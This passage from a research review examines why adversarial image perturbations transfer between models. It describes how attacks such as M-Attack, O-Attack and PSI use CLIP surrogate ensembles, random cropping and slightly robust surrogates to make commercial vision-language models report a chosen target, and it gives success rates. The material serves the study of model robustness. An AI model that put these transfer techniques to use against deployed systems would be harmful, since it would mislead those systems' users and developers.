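where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the two models' vectors can have different lengths.

Nie and colleagues calculated these scores for 1,000 COCO pictures and their captions, using two CLIP encoders and the open models LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5. The surrogates and the attacked models were sometimes more alike at layers slightly before the final ones, as with the largest CLIP encoder and InternVL-3.5. Adding the late visual layers also improved the attack, raising its average success rate on six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2% in a version without dropout.

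This is good evidence that late layers contribute to transfer, but not that they matter more than early ones, because the comparison covered only the last five layers of each model. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared entire image classifiers and found the highest similarity in the early layers, which typically respond to edges and textures. Similarity fell in the middle layers and rose again in some of the final ones. Low-level and high-level representations could therefore both contribute to transfer.

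Kernel alignment also does not always reliably predict which attacks will transfer. Klause and Bunzel predicted transfer from network similarity with more than 90% accuracy for some types of attack, but the results varied with the subset of data. This is partly because the measure ignores rotation. For the two networks in the theorem, it equals 1 whenever Q is a rotation, yet on average only about 2.5% of an internal attack transfers when H is 1,024. Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap in real language models when they gave independently developed models the same texts. The average cosine similarity between the models' vectors was below 0.05, but kernel alignment was as high as 0.99 for some pairs.

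Kernel alignment is more relevant to embedding matching, because rotation does not matter there. But Nie and colleagues measured this alignment on unaltered pictures, and two encoders could arrange those pictures in the same way and still respond differently to a perturbation. The attacks' success is more direct evidence that the encoders respond alike to altered pictures.

### Common ancestry

The same altered image may mislead different models because their image encoders are related, even if the models don't have the same concepts. All seven attacks that Nie and colleagues compare use at least one CLIP encoder as a surrogate. Many open vision-language models take their encoder from CLIP or from a similar model such as SigLIP, which also learned by matching images with captions. The training pictures probably overlap too, since much of the data comes from the internet. The encoders could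 therefore have learned the same peculiarities.

The training method seems to affect how alike models are. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) used kernel alignment to measure the similarity between many pairs of vision models on different image datasets. It concluded that the training objective determines how consistently those similarities hold across datasets.

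*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) provides more direct evidence by testing whether attacks could stop models from matching pictures with their captions. An existing attack called DRA, computed on a CLIP encoder with a transformer design, succeeded in 81% to 84% of cases on a CLIP encoder with a convolutional design, but in only 52% to 62% on ALBEF and TCL, two models outside the CLIP family. The two CLIP encoders process pixels quite differently, so similar training seems to matter more here than similar design. However, these attacks only had to break a correct match, which is easier than making a model report a chosen target.

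Common training does not always make an attack transfer between models, however. *DarkLLM* (2026) includes attacks on SAM, a model that outlines the objects in a picture and comes with several alternative encoders. Perturbations optimized on one encoder worked less well on the others, even though all of them serve the same task. To make attacks transfer within the CLIP family, *DarkLLM* optimized them against a large pool of CLIP encoders with different designs and training data.

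Surrogates from outside the CLIP family also help, which suggests that common ancestry is not the whole explanation. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) used five classifiers trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs, without captions, to guide an attack on a CLIP encoder, and they made the attack more effective. The attack also queried the CLIP encoder as it ran, so this was not pure transfer, but the classifiers' gradients would have helped little if they were unrelated to CLIP's weak points.

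*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined three kinds of surrogate: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from images without captions) and InternVL3 (a small vision-language model). Removing any of the three reduced transfer, and removing CLIP reduced it most. The paper's explanation is that the encoders in vision-language models are closely aligned with representations learned from images and text together. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2, which also learned from images and captions, reduced transfer too, so this kind of training alone does not make an encoder as good a surrogate as CLIP.

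Surrogates from outside the CLIP family evidently contribute something that CLIP encoders lack, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' attacks on OpenAI's newest models. But these experiments used them alongside CLIP encoders, so the results do not show how well an attacker could redirect a commercial model without CLIP.

Natively multimodal models, which developers train on images and text together instead of attaching an existing encoder to a finished language model, offer another check. Gupta and colleagues did not study these models, but Nie and colleagues did. O-Attack redirected both Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4, which their developers present as natively multimodal, on more than 80% of images. Transfer therefore extends beyond systems with a separately attached encoder. Joint training does not remove the confound, though, because a natively multimodal model may still contain an encoder that first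 learned by matching images with captions, and its training images may overlap with CLIP's.

A cleaner test would compute a perturbation on a surrogate that had never learned from captions and try it on a model trained on a separate collection of pictures. If the perturbation made that model output the target, this would suggest that learning from pictures of the same world is enough for transfer. Some researchers go further and argue that models' representations converge as the models grow. Gupta and colleagues point out that such convergence could eventually make even internal attacks transfer. The opposite trends in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do not yet support this, though undisclosed defenses could have affected either trend.

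### Agreement among machines

Even if unrelated models responded alike to an altered image, people might respond differently. For example, online photographs of harbors might tend to have a faint texture that people never notice. An encoder of any design that learned to match pictures with captions could use this texture as evidence of a harbor. An attacker who added the texture to a picture of a dog could mislead many models at once, while people would still see only a dog.

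Transfer is evidence against the idea that each network's errors come entirely from accidents of its own weights. The alien-features reading predicts transfer, but we would also expect it if the models shared concepts with people and the perturbation pushed toward one of those concepts. Comparing models only with other models cannot separate these explanations, because the models would agree in either case.

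## Visible traces of the target in perturbations that transfer

Researchers can see what an attack has added to a picture by subtracting the source image and magnifying the difference. If models and people share concepts, perturbations that work on many models should show traces of the target. Published examples tend to fit this prediction, but there are few of them, and the techniques that improve transfer also favor patterns large enough for people to see.

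### What the magnified perturbations look like

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed M-Attack, presented in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, after studying images from three earlier attacks that had failed to redirect commercial models. The changes to these images were spread almost evenly and had no clear shapes. Depending on the attack, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract" to describe 6% to 29% of the failed images, and Gemini 2.0 did so for 45% to 76%.

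Li and colleagues also printed perturbations from several attacks at five times their real strength, with extra sharpness and color. They report seeing almost nothing of the target in AttackVLM's altered images, rough shapes in those of SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, and finer detail in M-Attack's. These descriptions are the researchers' impressions of selected pictures, not measurements. The success rates on GPT-4o rise in the same order, from 2% for AttackVLM to 9% for SSA-CWA, 42% for AnyAttack and 95% for M-Attack. M-Attack changed each pixel value by an average of 3.0% of the full range, compared with 4.8% for AnyAttack and 5.9% for SSA-CWA, so its advantage does not come from larger changes.

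Such impressions depend on which attacks are compared. Nie and colleagues show magnified perturbations for three pairs of source and target images, and they describe M-Attack's, among others, as fragmented or dominated by irregular fine patterns. O-Attack's perturbations show cleaner outlines of the target's objects, even at the smaller budget of 12/255. M-Attack is therefore an example of clear structure in one paper and of poor structure in another, and in both papers the comparison favors the researchers' own method.

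The clearest published example of a visible target outline comes from AnyAttack, a rather weak attack. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) shows a picture of a piano that AnyAttack had altered toward a picture of a horse. A horse-like outline is visible in the altered picture, and GPT-5 reported a horse. GPT-5 still identified a piano in an image from another attack that had no such outline. This is only one picture, though, and in the same paper AnyAttack succeeded on only 24.5% of images against GPT-5, compared with 73.8% for M-Attack.

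Yao and colleagues' own attack, PSI, had a 78.6% success rate. It uses an image generator to alter the picture in many small steps, each of which also makes the result more like a natural photograph. It sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. The researchers reason that surrogates and commercial models were both trained on natural pictures, so they are more likely to respond similarly to an image that still resembles one. By LPIPS, a standard estimate of how different two pictures look, PSI's images were closer to their sources (0.192) than M-Attack's (0.209) and much closer than AnyAttack's (0.478). Good transfer therefore does not require a conspicuous change. However, LPIPS measures only the distance from the source, so PSI's images could still contain parts of the target that blend in well.

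### Why the search favors larger patterns

At each step, M-Attack cuts a random rectangle covering at least half of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size, and adjusts the picture so that the rectangle's embedding moves closer to that of the target or a crop of the target. An attack that always compares whole pictures can scatter small signals that add up to "harbor" only when the encoder receives all of them in their exact positions. With cropping, each large part of the picture has to produce an embedding close to the harbor's by itself, even as its position and size change.

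Whole-picture matching gave the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates and the lowest success rate on the commercial models. A perturbation can therefore match the target very closely on one encoder but not on other models. Rotating or shifting the picture, which like cropping changes what each part of the encoder receives, worked fairly well in place of cropping, while changing the colors did not.

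Zhao and colleagues express the effect of averaging in a formula. They split the gradient from one crop into a part μ that all crops share and a remainder that depends on the particular crop. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the remainders, the variance of the average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K)·ρσ².

With ten crops and uncorrelated remainders (ρ = 0), the variance falls to 10%, while μ is unchanged. With ρ = 0.3, the variance falls only to 37%, because the crops share some errors. In one test, using a single crop instead lowered M-Attack-V2's success rate from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna.

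Using several surrogates works the same way. A pattern that affects only one encoder contributes little to the average, and O-Attack's variance penalty discourages it further. Without the combination of surrogates, M-Attack's success rate dropped by about 40%. In Li and colleagues' pictures, perturbations made with small-patch surrogates showed finer detail, while those made with 32-pixel patches kept more of the overall structure.

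A fine pattern that depends on the exact position of the patch grid rarely survives cropping and enlarging, because a shift of a few pixels spoils it and enlarging a crop blurs it. A broad curve or the edge of a roof survives much better, which probably explains some of the visible structure. M-Attack's changes gather in the center of the picture because nearly every crop includes it.

Averaging over surrogates selects for features they share, whether or not people can see them. The search would keep even a faint texture that all the encoders had learned, if it survived cropping and resizing. Recognizable parts of the target are therefore more informative than large-scale structure alone.

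### Averaging over 270 networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, used averaging much more extensively and measured what people could recognize. They suspected that every network's perturbation contains recognizable features, but that these are hard to see because the gradient is noisy and each network has learned only some of them. They took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, made ten copies of each with slightly different random noise, and computed a perturbation for every copy on each of 270 image classifiers. They then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph.

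Four groups of 12 people each looked at 50 of the averaged perturbations and chose a label for each from the 20 classes. Excluding the best and worst score in each group, they were right 80.7% of the time, against 5% for guessing. The researchers did not test people on perturbations from a single network, but VGG-16, a classifier not used to make the perturbations, identified 56% of the averaged perturbations and only 5.5% of the single-network ones. The shapes also appeared when the researchers left out the random noise, though less clearly.

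However, people recognized the source. These attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success, and the averaged perturbation for a photograph of a shark looked like a shark with light and dark reversed. Adding it to the photograph reduces the shark's contrast, which Menn and colleagues call the masking effect. This is good evidence that the classifiers rely partly on shapes people recognize, but it doesn't show that a perturbation that redirects a classifier to a target depicts that target.

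The averaged perturbations were also stronger. At a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255, they lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network lowered it only to 63.3%. To test whether the recognizable features were responsible, Menn and colleagues split each averaged perturbation along the outline of the object. The part inside the outline lowered accuracy to between 32% and 37%. The part outside lowered it only to between 61% and 69%, even though that part covered a larger area. The changes inside the outline therefore matter more, but the visible shape may not be the reason, because the inside part also contains whatever fine pattern remains there.

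The evidence for targeted attacks consists of two examples. A Siamese cat altered toward "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen altered toward "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. Menn and colleagues deliberately chose related classes. When they turned a car into a snake, the changes differed between networks, and the features tended to cancel out when averaged.

The target may still be visible in perturbations from attacks on vision-language models, even though these attacks usually involve unrelated scenes. Menn and colleagues averaged finished perturbations, whereas M-Attack and O-Attack optimize one perturbation against all the surrogates together, so it has to work on all of them. A particular target picture also leaves fewer possibilities than a class label such as "snake".

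### Slightly robust surrogates

An attacker can also improve transfer by choosing a different kind of surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many meaningless-looking patterns in a perturbation are small pieces of things people recognize, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Different networks might learn different pieces. Adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand small perturbations, should make it depend more on the larger patterns, which other networks are more likely to share. On small photographs, targeted perturbations computed on a slightly adversarially trained network transferred much better than those computed on an ordinary one.

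Later that year, the same researchers extended the test to larger photographs and to CLIP in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). They computed perturbations on versions of ResNet-50 and counted how often CLIP, used as a classifier with 1,000 labels, chose the target label. The rate was 0.4% with an ordinary ResNet-50, 11.2% with one trained against perturbations of length 0.1, and 26.7% with one trained at length 1. Length here is the square root of the summed squared changes. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, changes each value by less than one step out of 255, so these networks were only slightly robust. The attacks could change each value by up to 16 steps.

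Transfer to ordinary convolutional classifiers was best at a length of about 0.1 and fell as robustness increased further. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks don't use some features that ordinary networks still use, so perturbations computed on the robust networks don't change those features. If so, ordinary networks use both patterns they share with robust networks and others that robust training removes, and some of the latter could be alien features.

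*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) offers an explanation that relies less on shared features. Slight adversarial training helps transfer by making a network smoother, meaning that its gradient changes less between nearby inputs. But it also makes the network's gradients less similar to those of the model under attack, which hurts transfer, so a little training could give the best balance. The benefit itself seems solid, since *Everywhere Attack* (2025) also found stronger targeted transfer from slightly robust surrogates, including to Swin, a transformer-based classifier.

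In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested complete vision-language models, keeping the projector and language model fixed and changing only the vision encoder. They used ordinary CLIP and three adversarially trained versions of it. Perturbations transferred weakly from ordinary CLIP to the robust encoders, and more strongly from one robust encoder to another. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust encoders are sensitive to similar changes. But their main protocol counts any wrong answer as a success, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks meant to make a model report a chosen target.

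### A faint picture or a product of the search

If traces of the target are visible, the model may be responding to a real but faint picture that people discount. A person who looks closely at the altered piano image may see a ghostly horse and still answer "piano", because the piano is much easier to see. A model that answers "horse" would then share the person's concept of a horse but weigh the evidence differently.

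Some of the models' answers support this. GPT-5 described the horse in AnyAttack's picture as an overlay. Yao and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded without the answer mentioning overlays or similar signs of manipulation. For AnyAttack on GPT-5, this rate was 11.2%, less than half its overall success rate of 24.5%. For M-Attack, it was 54.5%, compared with an overall success rate of 73.8%, so in most of its successes GPT-5 reported the target as an ordinary part of the scene.

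Alternatively, the search may select for visible structure, and then the traces reveal little about what models normally use. The best evidence for this is Li and colleagues' result for whole-picture matching, where the surrogates gave their highest similarity scores to the perturbations that transferred worst. A perturbation could therefore score highly on those encoders without structure that other models recognize, but it needed that structure to work on an unknown model. This interpretation fits the artifact reading if the patterns that fail to transfer exploit interference inside one network, but it is also compatible with alien features that happen to accompany the visible ones.

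Testing models on a simple blend of the source and target images, made without optimization, would help to separate the two interpretations. A blend of about 94% source and 6% target contains a faint picture of the target but changes no pixel value by more than the usual limit of 16/255. If commercial models' descriptions of such blends often mentioned the target, the models would be responding to the depiction itself. Attackers optimize for hundreds of steps, so a faint picture alone is probably much less effective.

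Researchers could then split successful perturbations into a coarse part, which contains the visible outlines, and a fine part, scale both to the same average size, and test each on models that were not used as surrogates. People would look at each magnified part and choose the target from a list, much as Menn and colleagues' participants did. If the coarse part redirected the models and worked best where people could identify the target, the depiction would be contributing to the transfer. If the fine part worked just as well although people could not identify the target from it, the outlines would be a by-product, and the models would be responding to something people do not see.

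## Non-robust features: predictive patterns that people do not use

A pattern too faint for people to notice can still be good evidence of what a photograph shows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) based the best-known case for the alien-features reading on this possibility. They argued that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use anything that predicts the label, and that nothing in its training favors ears or a tail over a faint texture that predicts equally well.

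### What makes a feature non-robust

Take a task with two classes, where the label y is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature, in Ilyas and colleagues' definition, is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. The feature is useful if, for some ρ above 0,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E stands for the average over all images and their labels. In other words, f tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. A useful feature is robust if it still points the right way after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image, so that for some γ above 0,

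E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where the minimum is over the allowed perturbations. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Suppose two features both have an average of 0.5 on unaltered images. If an attacker can shift the first by only 0.1, its average falls to 0.4 and it is robust. If the attacker can shift the second by 2, its average falls to −1.5, and it now points to the wrong class.

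The definitions count a feature as non-robust if a small change can reverse it, whether or not people perceive or use it. Some fine details that people do use, such as the texture of fur, might therefore be non-robust.

### Training on pictures that look mislabeled

To find out whether perturbations contain useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a target class and computed a perturbation that made the classifier choose it. Each perturbation was small enough that, if spread evenly, it would change each pixel value by about two steps out of 255. They then gave the altered photograph the target's label, so a picture that people would call a dog might be labeled "frog". They trained a new network from scratch on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs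 with their correct labels.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports two versions of the experiment. In one, the target class was picked at random for each photograph. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so all dogs were relabeled "frog" and all frogs "horse". The paper also reports both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals.

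| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random relabeling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed relabeling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The restricted ImageNet column is harder to interpret because 118 of its 203 ImageNet categories are dogs, so a network that happened to be biased toward "dog" would score well.

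The fixed version gives stronger evidence. In its training pictures, both the visible dog and the perturbation predict the label "frog". A network that learned from the visible dog would call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to zero on the test. To score above chance, a network must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of frogs. Perturbations that only exploited flaws peculiar to the first classifier would not have helped, because they would have taught the new network a pattern that real frogs don't have.

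Ilyas and colleagues also scored the new network against the shifted labels, where the right answer for a dog is "frog". It matched the shifted labels in 16.2% of cases and the true labels in 43.7%, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content. When they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained classifier instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% agreement for the true labels and 65.5% for the shifted ones. Such a classifier is hard to fool with small changes, so its perturbations presumably contained little useful information.

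The explanation also covers transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabeled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made to fool the original classifier.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found the same basic result in medical images. They ran the random version on five datasets, and the new networks beat chance on all five. On one set of tissue images, the networks reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. The networks were again small, and the images were only 32 pixels wide.

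### Leaks, copies and definitions

After random relabeling, a new network could still learn from small shifts in robust features, which people might well use. For example, if a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1, random labels make the original values cancel out on average, but the shifts toward the assigned labels remain. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on only robust features. The classifier got 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after random relabeling, but 6.81%, below chance, after fixed relabeling. So leakage explains part of the 63.3% and, judging by this test, none of the 43.7%.

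Another objection is that the new network merely copies the old one. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, which rules out copying the weights. The new network may well copy the old one's features, but this would help it on ordinary photographs only if those features were useful there.

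Under this definition, the sum of a robust feature and a useless, fragile quantity may count as useful and non-robust, even though all its usefulness comes from the robust part. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, but note that such mixtures cannot explain the fixed-relabeling result. A perturbation would flip only the useless part, so the new network would associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail the test.

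### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attacker can also fool a classifier without using features that other networks share. The usual attack minimizes a loss L(f, x, t), which is low when classifier f confidently assigns the target label t to image x. Nakkiran added a second term, the average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over ten other classifiers trained on the same data, where y is the true label. The attack therefore searches for an image that fools f but that the other ten still classify correctly.

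With a budget of 8/255, this attack fooled f in 98.6% of cases, but a newly trained network gave the target label to only 0.8% of the attack's images, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabeling experiment with these images. The new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted labels, so it had learned the visible content and nothing useful from the perturbations.

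Nakkiran also built a task that has no non-robust features on any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand very large perturbations on this task, but a deep network trained until it had memorized the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a tiny perturbation.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, and that fixing flaws in the networks would therefore not remove the vulnerability. They also noted that the examples without useful features did not transfer, which they saw as support for their account of transfer.

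The useful patterns in an ordinary perturbation may not be what fools the classifier. Nakkiran suggests that each step of the usual attack has two components, one that adds something of the target and one that exploits a flaw. When an attack turns a dog into a plane, the picture may become slightly bluer because planes usually appear against the sky. A new network could learn about planes from the blue tint even if the flaw was the main reason the attack succeeded. Engstrom and colleagues answer that a new network would then have learned mainly from the visible dogs, whereas theirs learned mainly from the perturbations. However, when Nakkiran ran the fixed version with the usual attack at 8/255, the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. The result therefore seems to depend on how one runs the attack, and the reply is only partly convincing. Relabeling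 shows that perturbations contain useful patterns, but it doesn't measure how much those patterns contribute to fooling the classifier.

### How many adversarial examples use shared features

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to sort individual adversarial examples into the two kinds. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random seed, and averaged the probabilities these four gave to each class. Writing p(x) for this average, they scored each pair of a source image x and an altered image x′ by

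JS(p(x), p(x′)) / r,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and r is its average for ordinary images from the two classes concerned. A score near 1 means that the other networks also see the altered image as something different. A score near 0 means that they see hardly any change, and Crawford and colleagues call such an image an adversarial bug.

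The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with scores below each of several thresholds. Its last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors weights that still work after small changes.

| Perturbation budget | Ordinary network, score below 0.01 | Ordinary network, score below 0.10 | Sharpness-aware network, score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
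| 1/255 | 23.1% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 14.3% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.3% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs are therefore common among the smallest successful perturbations and very rare at 8/255, even though the attacker did nothing to avoid them. At 1/255 the ordinary network still classified 66.5% of images correctly, so the first row covers a minority of attempts.

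Sharpness-aware training reduced the bugs without making the shared features more robust. The smallest change that altered those features averaged about 3/255 for both networks in the table, compared with 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. This suggests that the two weaknesses are distinct. Bugs were also more fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recolored images from an ordinary attack, the network still gave the target label 95.1% of the time. After the same changes to images made non-transferable by Nakkiran's method, the network went back to the original label 85.7% of the time.

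The attacks on commercial vision-language models use perturbation limits of 8/255 or 16/255 and work on networks the attacker has never seen, so by this standard they exploit shared features. But the score measures only agreement among networks trained on the same data, so it would also count a quirk that all such networks develop, and it doesn't measure whether people use the feature. The rival superposition account may overlap with this one, since *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarial training removes exactly the non-robust features in synthetic data.

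### Useful only for some kinds of training

If non-robust features are real properties of images, one might expect any good method of learning from images to benefit from them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this with a related dataset from Ilyas and colleagues. Each picture in it looks like one photograph, but a small perturbation makes an ordinary classifier represent it like a second photograph, whose label it has. Li and colleagues compared this dataset with a "robust" version, made the same way from an adversarially trained classifier, in which the pictures visibly resemble the labeled class.

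Li and colleagues trained networks on both datasets in four ways. One used labels, and the other three used contrastive learning (matching different views of the same picture), filling in masked patches, and removing noise, all without labels. They fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained in the same way on ordinary photographs. For contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.791 with robust features and 0.433 with non-robust ones. In the worst of the four cases, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.307. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

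The comparison is somewhat biased against non-robust features, though. A method that never sees the labels will mostly learn what stands out in the images, and in the non-robust dataset what stands out is a photograph unrelated to the label. Training doesn't reward the network for detecting the faint pattern added to the photograph, so the network may not learn the pattern even if it does indicate a frog.

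Li and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem because it used networks trained on ordinary photographs. Perturbations transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways. The features a network relies on therefore seem to depend on its training objective as well as its data. This limits the claim that all good models will find the same non-robust features, but it gives little reason to think that people use those features. A pattern that helps with only one kind of training may be even less likely to matter in human vision.

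### Fragments of things people recognize

Many non-robust features would be much less alien if, as Springer and colleagues hypothesize, they are small pieces of recognizable things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call these features entangled with robust ones, and distinguish them from artifacts, which predict the label but are unrelated to any part a person would name.

To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, they trained a classifier by fixed relabeling, so that only non-robust features could help it. They then tested it on pictures rebuilt from the representations of an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifier should do no better than chance, and probably worse, because it had learned to connect robust features with the wrong classes. It scored between 11.1%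 and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 22% to 24% on nine groups of ImageNet animals, where chance is 11%.

These effects are small, and they depend on the test pictures containing only robust features, which Crawford and colleagues give a reason to doubt. When they trained an ordinary network on a dataset built in the same way, most successful attacks on it at 8/255 again exploited shared non-robust features. The supposedly robust pictures must therefore have let the network learn such features, and Springer and colleagues' classifier may have learned them too. Crawford and colleagues take their finding as a sign that the two kinds of feature are entangled, so that one cannot cleanly separate them in a picture.

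In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,140 unaltered ImageNet photographs that an ordinary classifier got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. Removing the finest detail from these photographs let the ordinary classifier recognize 31.8% of them. The researchers then transplanted the fine detail onto photographs that both classifiers had recognized. The mistake carried over in only 0.17% of cases, which suggests that the detail was not a sign of the wrong class on its own.

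The 31.8% is limited evidence because the pictures were chosen from those the ordinary classifier had got wrong, so its score could not have fallen. The failed transplants are better evidence, and they suggest that fine detail affects the classifier mainly in combination with the larger shapes around it. A nose texture, for example, would count for little away from a nose. This is compatible with entanglement, although an alien feature could also depend on its surroundings.

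### From small classifiers to CLIP

Most of these experiments used classifiers with about ten classes, and many used images only 32 pixels wide. CLIP's training also rewards any pattern that helps to find the right caption, so it could well have learned non-robust features. It is less clear whether CLIP relies on them more or less than a small classifier does. A faint texture that separates frogs from horses may not help much in picking one caption out of 32,768, but any extra evidence helps when so many of the captions are similar.

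Nobody seems to have published the relabeling experiment for CLIP. Researchers would perturb each picture toward another picture's caption, pair it with that caption, and train a new encoder on the mismatched pairs. If the new encoder could then match ordinary photographs with their captions, the perturbations would contain patterns useful for describing pictures as well as for sorting them into ten classes.

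The existing direct tests measure transfer, and their results are mixed. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) tested ALIGN, another model trained on images and captions, on pictures altered to fool CLIP, and found that ALIGN had some resistance to them. At least some of these perturbations must therefore exploit something particular to CLIP, much like the bugs in small classifiers.

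However, Springer and colleagues redirected CLIP's predictions with perturbations made using a ResNet-50 trained without captions. They take this as a sign that the two networks use overlapping features despite their different training. But the attack worked much better when the ResNet-50 was slightly robust than when it was trained normally. The features that CLIP has been shown to share with a classifier are therefore mostly ones that survive some adversarial training. The most fragile patterns, which best fit the alien-features reading, seem to have transferred much less. CLIP may still have other fragile patterns that it learned from training with captions, and other caption-trained encoders could share those.

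## Superposition and unconstrained search: errors without alien features

A network can make adversarial errors even if people would recognize every feature it uses. Small changes to many pixels can add up, features that share a layer can interfere with one another, and an optimizer that sets every pixel freely can produce images unlike any photograph. The artifact reading relies on these mechanisms. Researchers have demonstrated each of them in simple settings, but it is much harder to tell how much they contribute to the errors of large models.

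### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues offer a linear explanation, in which small changes to many pixels add up. If a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 input values and the weights are equal in size, a change aligned with the weights has 388 times the typical effect of equally large random noise. Training on random noise therefore does little to prepare a network for an attack. A digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on noisy images still misclassified 86.2% of adversarially perturbed digits, only about three percentage points fewer than one trained normally.

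Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that an ordinary picture's score also grows with the number of pixels, so the attack need not become relatively more powerful. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels across and trained a linear classifier on each size. At both sizes, they had to change each pixel by an average of about 16% of its range to make the classifier misclassify 99% of the digits. They also made two classes of pictures with random noise on the left half. The right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, and the only way to change its answer was to turn the black half white or the white half black, which people would also call a change of class.

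The objection holds if the weights resemble the real difference between the classes, because an ordinary picture's score then adds up across pixels just as the attack's effect does. It fails if the classifier also responds strongly to something that hardly varies in ordinary pictures. Suppose each picture is summarized by two numbers, the first of which is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The second is unrelated to the animal and stays within 0.01 of zero. A classifier that adds the first number to ten times the second gets every ordinary picture right, because the second term never exceeds 0.1. But an attacker can make it classify a dog as a cat by lowering the second number by little more than 0.1, whereas the first would have to fall by more than 1. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting, and found more of it in linear classifiers that overfitted their training data. The second number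 predicts nothing about the animal, so it is not a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

Rare mistakes may also be enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions. They proved a bound that connects any classifier's error rate on this dataset to the average distance between an input and the nearest misclassified one, and the networks they trained came close to it. Even a low error rate on this dataset therefore puts mistakes close to typical inputs, whatever features the classifier uses. The proof does not cover photographs.

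### How overlapping features interfere

Superposition makes features overlap because a layer of 768 numbers, for example, has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i in a picture, and fᵢ its direction, a vector of length 1. The layer holds the sum h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, and later layers read feature j by computing

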